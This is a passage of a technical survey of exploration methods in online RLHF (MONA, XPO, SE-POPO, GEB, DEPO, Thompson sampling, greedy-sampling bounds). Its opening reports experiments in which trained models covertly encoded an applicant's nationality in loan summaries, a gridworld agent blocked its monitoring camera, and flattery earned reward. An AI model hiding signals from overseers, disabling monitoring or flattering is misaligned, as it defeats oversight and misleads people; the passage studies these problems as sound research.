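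In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries revealed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With *MONA*'s training method, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

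Training this way reduces performance, because the policy will rarely discover a good plan that its overseer cannot recognise as good, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In a small gridworld, longer optimisation horizons improved performance, especially when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but also led the agent to block the camera that monitored it. According to the paper, systems as of January 2025 probably did not need the method.

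*MONA* also does nothing about single steps that earn undeserved reward, and the paper names sycophancy as an example. This limit matters more for ordinary chat, where an answer is usually a single step. If an overseer approves a flattering answer on the spot, $r^A$ contains the same bias as $s$.

*MONA* nonetheless objects to using hindsight as the remedy and discusses RLHS specifically. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model used the summary to make the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how the result scored. The hidden signals returned because summaries that pushed the frozen model towards the profitable decision earned more approval. The paper recommends basing approval on the overseer's own prediction and using other oversight methods to deal with flattery.

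The two sets of experiments conflict less than this suggests, because they differ in whether the outcome measure is right. In the shop, the outcome is whether the product has the feature the customer needs, which is the right thing to reward. In the loan task, the outcome score favours discrimination, so feedback based on it teaches the policy to discriminate. Hindsight is the better choice when consequences are easy to verify and the answer cannot affect how anyone verifies them. When the outcome measure is suspect, an overseer's forecast may be safer, provided the overseer can judge the current step.

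## How do exploration bonuses work?

Most exploration bonuses are based on *optimism*. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, the learner picks one that gives its best policy the highest score, then uses that policy. If the reward function is right, the policy does well immediately. Otherwise, the policy generates responses that the reward function overrates, and new comparisons of those responses correct the error.

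Leave out the prompt, and let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value of $J_\beta$ that any policy can reach when the reward is $r$. The optimistic learner chooses

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r \big\{-\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha\, J^*(r)\big\}.$$

The first term measures fit, the second measures how well a policy could do, and $\alpha$ sets the rate of exchange between them.

In the earlier example of the disappearing response, A and B have reward 0 and C has lost both of its comparisons. Ordinary fitting gives C a reward of $-1$, the lowest allowed. Moving C to $+1$ instead lowers the log-likelihood by exactly 1 for each loss, or 2 in total, and would raise it by 1 for each win. The move also raises $J^*$ from about 0 to 0.275. With $\alpha$ above 7.2, the increase in $\alpha J^*$ exceeds the drop in log-likelihood, so the policy keeps writing C, and the next batch contains about 19 comparisons with it. If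 C is poor, with $s=-1$, it loses about 14 of those, and a learner with $\alpha=8$ drops it. With $\alpha=50$, a reward of $+1$ would still score higher than $-1$ after that batch, so too large an $\alpha$ wastes comparisons.

### One extra term in the DPO loss

Searching for an optimistic reward function is usually intractable for large models. Xie and colleagues use the KL penalty to avoid this search. Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss.

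The best policy for a reward $r$ satisfies, for every response $y$,

$$J^*(r) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both sides stay equal if we average over responses from any fixed distribution $\mu$:

$$J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we can choose the constant in $r$ that makes $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]=0$. Then $J^*$ equals $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\pi(y)]$ plus a constant. Being optimistic therefore amounts to lowering the average log-probability of responses drawn from $\mu$. XPO takes $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and minimises

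$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i),\qquad \tilde y_i\sim\pi_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\alpha$ now absorbs the factor $\beta$.

The new term lowers the probability of whatever the reference policy tends to write, without estimating uncertainty. The DPO loss counteracts this where comparisons favor those responses. But the loss depends only on the difference in log-probability within each compared pair, so A and B can both become less likely without increasing the loss, as long as their probabilities fall by the same factor. The freed probability goes to responses that the data do not keep unlikely.

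Each round of XPO has three steps.

1. The current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other.
2. A rater picks the better one, and the learner adds the comparison to the data.
3. The learner computes the policy that minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}$.

After the last round, the learner keeps the policy with the highest $J_\beta$, measured for instance on validation data. Unlike online DPO, the algorithm draws the second response from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues say that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore at small $\beta$, even when the reference policy covers the good responses well.

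Two other groups published similar bonuses in the same week of May 2024. VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) sets the constant in the reward with a separate *calibration policy* and draws both responses from the current policy. SELM (self-exploring language models) ends up with the same extra term as XPO. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM was published without a bound on the number of comparisons it needs, while VPO's bound covers linear rewards and grows exponentially as the KL coefficient shrinks.

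### What XPO guarantees

The proof starts from an identity. For a policy $\pi$, let $e(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-s(y)$ be the error of its implied reward. Applying the formula for $J^*$ to the true judgement $s$ and subtracting $J_\beta(\pi)$ gives, for any distribution $\nu$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi^*\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[e].$$

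With $\nu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bonus keeps the first part small. The DPO loss keeps $e$ nearly constant over responses that raters have compared, so that the last two terms almost cancel. The danger is that a new policy moves to responses unlike any in the data, where nothing restrains $e$. How often this can happen depends on the *coverability* of the set $\Pi$ of available policies:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

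Coverability depends on whether some distribution covers every policy reasonably well, and the learner never has to know which one. With three responses, the uniform distribution gives $C_{\text{cov}}\le 3$. The reference policy in the example covers C much worse, because a policy that always writes C is 50 times as likely to write it as the reference policy is.

Let $R$ be the width of the range of $s$, and let $M$ be a bound on $\beta\,|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$. With a suitable $\alpha$, XPO's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

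$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(M+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

For a fixed reward range, XPO needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Unlike the lower bound for online DPO, this bound has no factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy and that the learner minimises the loss exactly. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks, which is where exploration is supposed to help most. For text, the only general upper bound on $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of possible responses, which is enormous. The guarantee is useful only if the policies a network can represent are similar enough to make $C_{\text{cov}}$ far smaller,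 and nobody has measured that for a real model.

Xie and colleagues call the focus of the conference version purely theoretical, but an earlier version includes a small experiment in which they ran three rounds on a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. XPO beat iterative DPO by 29.4% to 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 27.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges chat responses. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than either difference. They also drew both responses from the current policy instead of using the sampler in the theorem.

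### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor $e^{2R}$ in the theorem becomes $e^{4R}$ in the number of comparisons, a factor of about 490 million when $R=5$. Xie and colleagues call this exponential dependence on $R$ an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the choice of opponents causes it.

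Suppose two good responses have rewards 5 and 6 points higher than a typical reference response. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. To separate those win rates by two standard errors, the learner needs about 2,050 comparisons for each response. If the two responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to tell them apart. XPO in its theoretical form always uses the reference policy as the opponent, so it needs many more comparisons whenever the reference policy is much worse than the current one.

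The remedy has two parts. The first is a bonus that counts wins instead of reward. In POPO (preference-incentive online preference optimisation), the bonus is the chance, according to the policy's own implied reward, that its response beats one from the sampler $\mu$:

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)\right].$$

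This can't exceed 1, so imagining a lead of 10 earns almost nothing more than imagining a lead of 5.

The second part turns POPO into SE-POPO ("SE" stands for "self-exploring") by updating the sampler. Training runs in about $R$ stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the sampler for the next. If the sampler is far below the optimum, the best response almost always beats it. POPO finds a policy that wins almost as often, and to win much more than half of its comparisons, that policy must exceed the sampler's reward by at least some constant. Repeating this about $R$ times brings the sampler close to the best responses, where the logistic curve is steep. From then on, a lemma limits the shortfall in reward to $20R$ times the shortfall in win rate, provided that the reward of the policy's response exceeds that of the sampler's by at most 1.

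SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total for $d$ features, up to logarithms. For $R=5$, the factor $R^7$ is about 78,000. SE-POPO's bound avoids the exponential factor, but the ratio between the two bounds is only a rough guide because they use different measures of task difficulty. The proof in the main text assumes that win probabilities are linear in the features (an appendix relaxes this) and that $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With a fixed $\beta$, the regret bound has a term proportional to $T$.

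The bonus above requires fresh responses from $\pi$ throughout training, which was too slow for Chen and colleagues' setup. They dropped the policy's own response from the formula and kept

$$\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right),$$

and they prove that for small $\beta$ this changes little. What remains looks a lot like XPO. Both terms push down responses that the sampler has written, except that POPO's push fades once a response has become rare.

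After three rounds on Llama-3-8B, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out training prompts, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. Both exploring methods wrote responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, because a policy can make the sampler's responses less probable by writing longer ones. They also ran DPO with different opponents, and its third-round win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. This difference agrees with their theory and doesn't come from a bonus, since DPO has none.

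### A bonus that cancels out

The optimistic objective at the start of this section has a loophole. Adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves the fit unchanged and raises $J^*$ by 10, but the best policy stays the same. The learner can therefore collect any bonus it likes without exploring. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that under a KL penalty, training with this bonus and training without it yield the same set of policies. (The example of C escaped the problem by holding A and B at 0.)

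Other penalties make the bonus harmful. With forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, the bonus turns into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

and the learner maximises it. The maximum is at $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the supposed exploration bonus pulls the policy back to where it started. In the paper's tests with forward KL and with Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two policies are, adding this bonus lowered the win rate in three of four cases, by as much as 3.6 points.

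The proof does not show that the methods people use are flawed. XPO and SELM, as implemented, minimise the average of $\log\pi$ under the reference policy, which has the opposite sign, and the paper treats them and VPO's implementation as valid special cases of its framework. XPO and SELM avoid the problem by choosing the reward's constant so that $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]=0$. VPO fixes the constant explicitly through its calibration policy, so the lemma seems to apply to a version of the theory that leaves the constant unfixed.

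The paper's positive contribution is a test for optimism. A bonus passes if its push on a response's probability is stronger for responses that past policies rarely wrote. Since nobody can compute how often past policies would have written a given text, the reference policy stands in for them. The *General Exploratory Bonus* (GEB) is a family of bonuses that pass. Under the KL penalty, three members are the averages, over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, of

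$$-\pi(y),\qquad \frac{1}{\pi(y)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{arctanh}\big(1-\pi(y)\big).$$

All three bonuses fall as $\pi(y)$ rises, so maximising them lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy often writes. Their scales differ enormously. In one experiment, their weights were 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. The implementation applies the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less probable.

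The table gives win rates against the starting model, under the KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

GEB leads or ties on both models and scores up to 2.6 points higher than DPO. Each older bonus beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other.

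A harder test used about 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, with a program to check the answers. Given 16 attempts per problem, GEB solved 64.6% to 65.8% of OlympiadBench, against 57.8% for DPO. On AIME 2025 it solved 28.2% to 29.5%, against 23.2%, a difference of about two problems in 30. Exploration should help in this setting because correct answers are rare. But each training pair consisted of one correct and one wrong answer, so the sampler had to find a correct answer before the learner could use it.

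A more basic limit of GEB's test is that the reference policy's probability does not depend on which responses raters have already compared. A rare response that has lost 500 comparisons counts as no more explored than an equally rare one that nobody has seen, and only the DPO loss distinguishes them.

### Comparing the wrong pairs

A third criticism concerns what an optimistic learner learns from its comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) argue that VPO favours responses whose reward is uncertain *relative to the calibration policy*, but then compares two of those responses with each other. This reduces the uncertainty between the two, which may not be the uncertainty that led VPO to favour them.

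Li and Yan give an example with three responses. Response 0 has reward 1, and responses 1 and 2 have reward 0. The reference policy generates each with probability $1/3$, and the calibration policy generates mostly response 0. With probability $4/9$, the first pair leaves out response 0. The reward gaps between response 0 and the other two then stay unknown, and the optimistic estimates put responses 1 and 2 far ahead. The policy generates almost only those two, so the comparisons give no information about response 0, whose probability drops to at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed. Li and Yan prove that with probability at least $4/(9e)$, about 16%, VPO stays at least $\tfrac12$ short of the optimum until round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. For $r_{\max}=1$, that is 74 rounds when $\beta=0.2$ and more than $10^{21}$ when $\beta=0.02$.

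The example depends on collecting one pair per round. A first batch of 50 pairs would almost certainly include response 0, but it would be less likely to include responses that the reference policy rarely generates.

XPO avoids this trap by comparing against the reference policy, the distribution that its optimism refers to. Li and Yan show that it can then fall into the other trap, the problem of landslide wins. If the reference policy nearly always writes a terrible response, two much better responses both beat it almost every time, and the learner cannot tell which is better. The lower bound here is weaker, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with probability at least $1/64$, so it proves that the inefficiency exists but not that it is severe.

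Their own algorithm makes the previous policy the opponent. Round $t$ compares a response from $\pi_{t-1}$ with one from $\pi_t$, and the next optimistic update calibrates against $\pi_t$. The comparison then addresses the uncertainty that $\pi_t$ was chosen for, and the opponent improves along with the policy. The regret grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ for $\beta=0.1$, and depends only polynomially on every other parameter, including the number of possible responses, $A$. Because the bound contains $A^2$ and covers a single prompt, it shows that the method can work in principle for short lists of responses but gives no useful guarantee for text.

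Chen and colleagues recommend comparing against a recent policy, and Li and Yan reach much the same advice by a different argument. Training loops that draw both responses from the current policy already come close to doing this.

### A bonus that depends on the data

None of the bonuses so far keeps a record of what raters have compared. DEPO, the method introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adds one using a tool from the theory of linear bandits (problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy payoff).

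Assume that the reward is linear, $r=\theta^\top\psi(y)$. A comparison of $y$ with $y'$ then tells the learner about $\theta$ only along the difference of their features,

$$\Delta=\psi(y)-\psi(y').$$

The matrix $V_t$ counts how often past comparisons have tested each direction:

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda>0$ keeps it invertible. Standard results show that with high probability the estimate $\hat\theta$ lies in an ellipsoid around the true $\theta^*$,

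$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top V_t\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\le c_t.$$

The ellipsoid is long in directions that few comparisons have tested. To turn this into a statement about one pair, write the error in its reward gap as $(V_t^{-1/2}\Delta)^\top\,V_t^{1/2}(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths:

$$\big|\Delta^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big|\;\le\;c_t\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top V_t^{-1}\Delta}\;=\;b_t(y,y').$$

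The *elliptical bonus* is a confidence width $c_t$ times a measure of how poorly the data cover the pair. DEPO puts it inside POPO's sigmoid, so the bonus becomes the highest plausible win rate.

Suppose responses have two features, length and use of sources, and $\lambda=1$. Raters have seen 99 pairs that differ by one unit of length and 3 that differ by one unit of sourcing, so $V=\operatorname{diag}(100,4)$. For a new pair that differs by one unit, the square root is $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ if the difference is in length and $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$ if it is in sourcing. With $c=1$, adding these to estimated gaps of 0.3 for length and 0 for sourcing gives optimistic gaps of 0.4 and 0.5, so the learner tries the better-sourced response even though its estimate is lower. One more comparison about sourcing would reduce its square root to about 0.45, while one more about length would barely change the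 square root for length.

The width that the theory prescribes is much larger than 1. It is

$$c_t=\frac{c_0}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt\lambda\,S+\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}\,\delta}}\right),\qquad \kappa=\sigma(S)\big(1-\sigma(S)\big),$$

where $S$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$ and $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. The division by $\kappa$ allows for the flat parts of the logistic curve, where a comparison says little. In the example, with $S=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $c_0=1$, this gives $c_t\approx 22.7$. The uncertainty about a one-unit difference in length is then 2.3 after 99 comparisons, although the true gap must lie between $-1$ and $1$. A bound that wide excludes nothing.

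Zhang and colleagues therefore set the scale from the data, dividing a constant (0.02 in the main runs) by the median of the square root over stored comparisons. If the median pair in the example differs in length, the bonus is 0.02 for length and 0.1 for sourcing. This scaling preserves the ratio of bonuses between directions, but the bonus for a typical pair no longer shrinks as data accumulate. To compute the features, they average a frozen reference model's last-layer activations over the response, then use a fixed random projection to reduce the result to 512 numbers. A standard formula updates $V_t^{-1}$ after each comparison without inverting the matrix again.

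Apart from logarithmic factors, the second of Zhang and colleagues' two regret bounds is never better than the first, although they present it as an improvement. In the first, worst-case bound, the regret from exploration grows like $d\sqrt T$ for $d$ features. In the second, which applies if the comparisons vary by at least $g$ in every direction, it becomes $\sqrt{dT/g}$ plus a constant. But they also assume that $\Delta$ has length at most 1, so its average squared length, which is at least $dg$, can't exceed 1. Hence $g\le 1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/g}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$. Both bounds also contain a factor exponential in $S$, the kind of dependence that SE-POPO removed.

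### DEPO on Llama-3-8B

The main experiment repeats Chen and colleagues' setup, with three rounds on Llama-3-8B and a reward model in place of the raters. The table shows the results after the third round, with the error bars that Zhang and colleagues report. The first two columns use held-out prompts from the training distribution, and the next two use AlpacaEval prompts. The same reward model judged the responses in all four columns. The last column shows scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark itself.

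| Method | Win rate, held-out | Reward, held-out | Win rate, Alpaca | Reward, Alpaca | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.66 | −2.36 ± 0.13 | 91.2 ± 0.47 | −0.02 ± 0.19 | 36.1 ± 0.57 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.57 | −2.11 ± 0.34 | 91.6 ± 0.35 | 0.64 ± 0.29 | 38.2 ± 0.68 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.54 | −2.02 ± 0.16 | 92.4 ± 0.67 | 0.60 ± 0.23 | 40.1 ± 0.71 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.53 | −1.94 ± 0.28 | 92.8 ± 0.39 | 0.66 ± 0.21 | 41.6 ± 0.60 |

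DEPO comes first in every column. If the error bars are standard errors, its lead in held-out win rate is 1.9 standard errors over DPO and 1.2 over POPO, which is suggestive at best. Its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is much clearer. All the methods are almost level after the first round, at 62.4% to 62.6%, and each further round adds 4 to 6 points with every method. So one more round of plain DPO adds about three times as many points as the best bonus.

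The average rewards for DPO and XPO in the first two rounds match Chen and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the two papers probably don't provide independent evidence on those baselines.

DEPO did best with a moderate weight on the bonus. Doubling $\alpha$ from $\sqrt T$ to $2\sqrt T$ lowered the held-out win rate from 74.1% to 72.4% and the average reward from $-1.94$ to $-3.54$. On AlpacaEval prompts, the reward fell from 0.66 to $-1.33$. Too much exploration would explain these drops, but not the similar held-out drop when $\alpha$ was reduced to a tenth of $\sqrt T$. The win rate there was 72.2% and the reward was $-3.89$, well below plain DPO's $-2.36$, although DEPO should behave nearly like DPO when the bonus is that small. Either results vary between runs by much more than the error bars indicate, or the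 methods differ in some way besides the bonus.

There is also reason to doubt that the elliptical term causes the gains. To avoid drawing new responses, DEPO in practice computes its bonus on the sampler's stored responses $y'$, as

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}+b_t\right).$$

The policy can't change $b_t$ here, so $b_t$ only alters the slope of the sigmoid, by at most a factor of $e^{b_t}$, or about 2% at the typical value of 0.02. The term's sign is also the opposite of POPO's, so maximising it makes the sampler's responses more probable. If the code follows the printed formula, the record of past comparisons has almost no influence on training.

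Zhang and colleagues offer direct evidence that DEPO's comparisons are more varied, but two of their figures conflict. They report that ten directions contain 59% of the total variation and that the effective number of directions is about 415 of 512 (81%). By their formula, if ten directions contain 59% of the variation, the effective number can be at most 29.

DEPO's largest lead over the next-best method came on programming problems, where test cases decided which of two programs was better. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones. With DPO it solved 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7%, and the results with XPO and POPO were within a percentage point of DPO's at every difficulty level. The experiment is worth repeating with several seeds and with $b_t$ set to zero, to show whether the elliptical term contributes anything.

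### Thompson sampling

An optimistic algorithm picks the response that scores highest under the most favourable plausible reward function. *Thompson sampling* instead draws a reward function at random, in proportion to its probability given the data, and picks the response that scores highest under that one. It therefore tries each response about as often as that response is likely to be the best.

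In the example, suppose that C's reward is initially equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. After two losses, the probability of $+1$ is $1/(1+e^2)$, about 12%. The learner therefore draws $+1$ in roughly one round out of eight, and in those rounds it writes C most of the time, which yields plenty of comparisons. Without exploration, C took 73 rounds on average to appear once. Thompson sampling has no $\alpha$ to tune, because the exploration fades by itself as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. It also suits large batches, because the learner can draw a new reward function for every prompt, so that some pairs in a batch test C and others do not, whereas an optimistic learner applies the same reward function to the whole batch.

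Researchers can't compute exact probabilities over the weights of a large reward model, so they usually use an ensemble instead. This is a group of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. Picking one member at random approximates drawing a plausible reward function, and disagreement among the members indicates uncertainty.

The main example for language models is SEA, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues. The policy generates several candidate responses to a prompt, then SEA draws a reward model at random from its ensemble and selects the candidate that model scores highest as the first response. For a service that learns from its own users, SEA selects the second response the same way with a new draw, so both responses are likely to be good. For a project that pays annotators, SEA instead selects the candidate for which the ensemble is most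 uncertain about which of the two responses would be preferred.

SEA keeps exploration out of the policy's loss, so it avoids the problems that bonuses have with constants and signs. It needs more computation, since every comparison requires many candidates and several reward scores. It also searches only among responses that the current policy writes. If the policy writes C with probability 1 in 7,300, a set of 20 candidates would contain it about once in 365 prompts. SEA can't select C for the other prompts, however uncertain the reward model is about it. Ensembles can also miss uncertainty, because members that share an architecture and most of their training may agree about responses that none of them has any data on.

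## When does a bonus correct a myopic update, and when does it not?

The case against exploration bonuses is theoretical. Under a KL penalty, there are strong guarantees for *greedy sampling*, which means fitting the reward and then using the optimal policy for that fit. This is the myopic update, with no bonus or steering term.

### Why the plain loop can learn quickly

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that greedy sampling has KL-regularised regret on the order of $\log T$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already reached this rate, but with an optimistic algorithm. The greedy result covers both Bradley-Terry preferences and preferences that no reward function can describe. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods that estimate uncertainty.

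Small errors in the reward do little harm when there is a KL penalty. If $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward, its shortfall is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_r)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r(y)-s(y)\big],$$

where the approximation holds for small errors. The shortfall depends on the square of the error. Take two equally good responses, a uniform reference and $\beta=0.2$. If the learner misjudges the gap between them by 0.1, the policy falls short by 0.0061. If it misjudges the gap by 0.05, the shortfall is 0.0016, about a quarter as much. Since the error after $t$ comparisons is typically about $1/\sqrt t$, the shortfall is about $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$. In standard bandit problems without the penalty, the worst-case total grows like $\sqrt T$.

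This argument has a gap. The comparisons come from earlier policies, so the learned reward may be accurate on the responses those policies generated but badly wrong on the ones that matter now. Wu and colleagues close the gap using the KL penalty again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimal policy gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Old data are therefore always informative about new responses, but the regret bound for general preferences gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

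An optimistic learner can avoid this factor. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that adds an explicit bonus, which for linear rewards is an elliptical bonus like DEPO's. If the optimistic reward is at least as high as the true one, the shortfall depends on the errors for responses that the new policy generates. Raters compare those responses next, which reduces the same errors that cause regret. For the usual KL penalty, the bound then grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. The $1/\beta$ factor is 5 at $\beta=0.2$, compared with 148 for the greedy bound, and 50 at $\beta=0.02$, compared with about $5\times10^{21}$.

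The two papers measure the complexity of the task somewhat differently, so these ratios are rough. Computing the bonus also requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, which is hard for a large model. Even so, the bonus has a theoretical advantage, because greedy sampling matches optimism only in the dependence on $T$, not in the dependence on $\beta$.

### What the greedy theorems assume

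Both greedy theorems, Wu and colleagues' and Kang's, rely on the following assumptions.

1. The raters' preferences stay fixed, so old and new comparisons describe the same target.
2. The set of models that the learner can fit includes the true one.
3. The reference policy gives every response that matters some probability.

Kang's proof that temperature-zero regret stays bounded also requires a clear gap between the best response and every other. The gap must hold on essentially every prompt and for every reward function in the class, not only the true one. Taken literally, this condition fails for text, because changing one comma in the best answer produces another that is almost exactly as good. Kang suggests reading the condition as a separation between candidate responses that users could tell apart. That is reasonable for a short list of candidates, but harder to justify for everything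 a language model might write.

The size of the constant matters too. Let $g_0$ be the *loss gap*, the smallest amount by which a substantially wrong reward function fits worse than the true one on pairs from the reference policy. In the online loop, both responses come from the current policy, which may write each of them $e^{-2B/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. For a pair, the guaranteed gap therefore shrinks to

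$$g=e^{-4B/\beta}\,g_0,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards. With $\beta=1$ and $B=5$, the factor is $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. The gap then enters squared, because distinguishing a difference of $g$ from noise takes on the order of $1/g^2$ comparisons. Kang's bound on the expected number of rounds with a substantially wrong top response is approximately

$$\frac{1+\log(2N)}{c},\qquad c=\frac{g^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2},$$

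where $N\ge1$ measures the size of the reward class. Even with $g_0=1$, the largest value the proof allows, this comes to more than $5\times10^{21}$ rounds. And $g_0$ can be small for its own reasons. In the example of the disappearing response C, which the reference policy writes 2% of the time, only 3.9% of reference pairs compare C with something else. A reward function that scores C at $-1$ instead of $+1$ then has a loss gap of only about 0.018.

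Kang also proves an offline theorem, in which every comparison comes from the reference policy and the error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This bound doesn't contain the factor $e^{-4B/\beta}$. The online guarantee is therefore weaker than the offline one, although online training usually does better in experiments. This suggests that the factor reflects a pessimistic step in the proof more than the behaviour of the online loop.

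Kang's simulation supports the same conclusion. It has six possible responses, a linear reward with 25 parameters, and 200 rounds, repeated 50 times for each value of $1/\beta$. Total temperature-zero regret was 7.5 for $1/\beta=1$, 5.9 for 2 and 5.5 for 3, and by the last round the top response was almost always right. A constant that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$ would not predict this decrease in regret. The main run used a problem chosen for its clear gap, but regret also levelled off on a harder problem, though sometimes later.

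However, the simulation is an easy test of exploration because the second response in each pair comes from a reference policy that is uniform over the six responses. Every response therefore appears in at least a sixth of the comparisons, regardless of the learner's estimates. Kang ran no tests with language models and says the theory should not be read as a prediction for full-scale training.

### When the good response is rare

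This simulation does not cover Xie and colleagues' counterexample, in which online DPO stays at least $1/8$ short of the optimum for exponentially many rounds. The result holds with constant probability for $\beta$ below about 0.087. The proof also covers offline DPO and iterative DPO, which collects a large batch from each policy.

For example, suppose the good response has $s=1$, the bad one has $s=0$, $\beta=0.02$, and the reference policy produces the good response once in 500 samples. The optimal policy would almost always produce it. But the first comparisons nearly all pair the bad response with itself, which gives the learner no information, so the policy stays where it started. After 250 rounds, there is a 37% chance that the good response has not appeared once.

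XPO almost always generates the good response from the second round on, because there are only two responses and the probability that its extra term takes from the bad one goes to the good one.

As with C, the plain loop does far worse after an unlucky loss. The good response loses its first comparison with probability 27%. If the learner limits the reward gap to 1 in either direction, the update after that loss multiplies the good response's odds by $e^{-50}$.

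Like XPO, Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws the second response of each pair from the reference policy. In this example, the good response would therefore keep appearing about once in 500 rounds even after a loss. In the earlier example, with 50 pairs per batch, C would appear in about one comparison per batch instead of once every 73 rounds. It would need six or seven comparisons on average to recover from its two unlucky losses.

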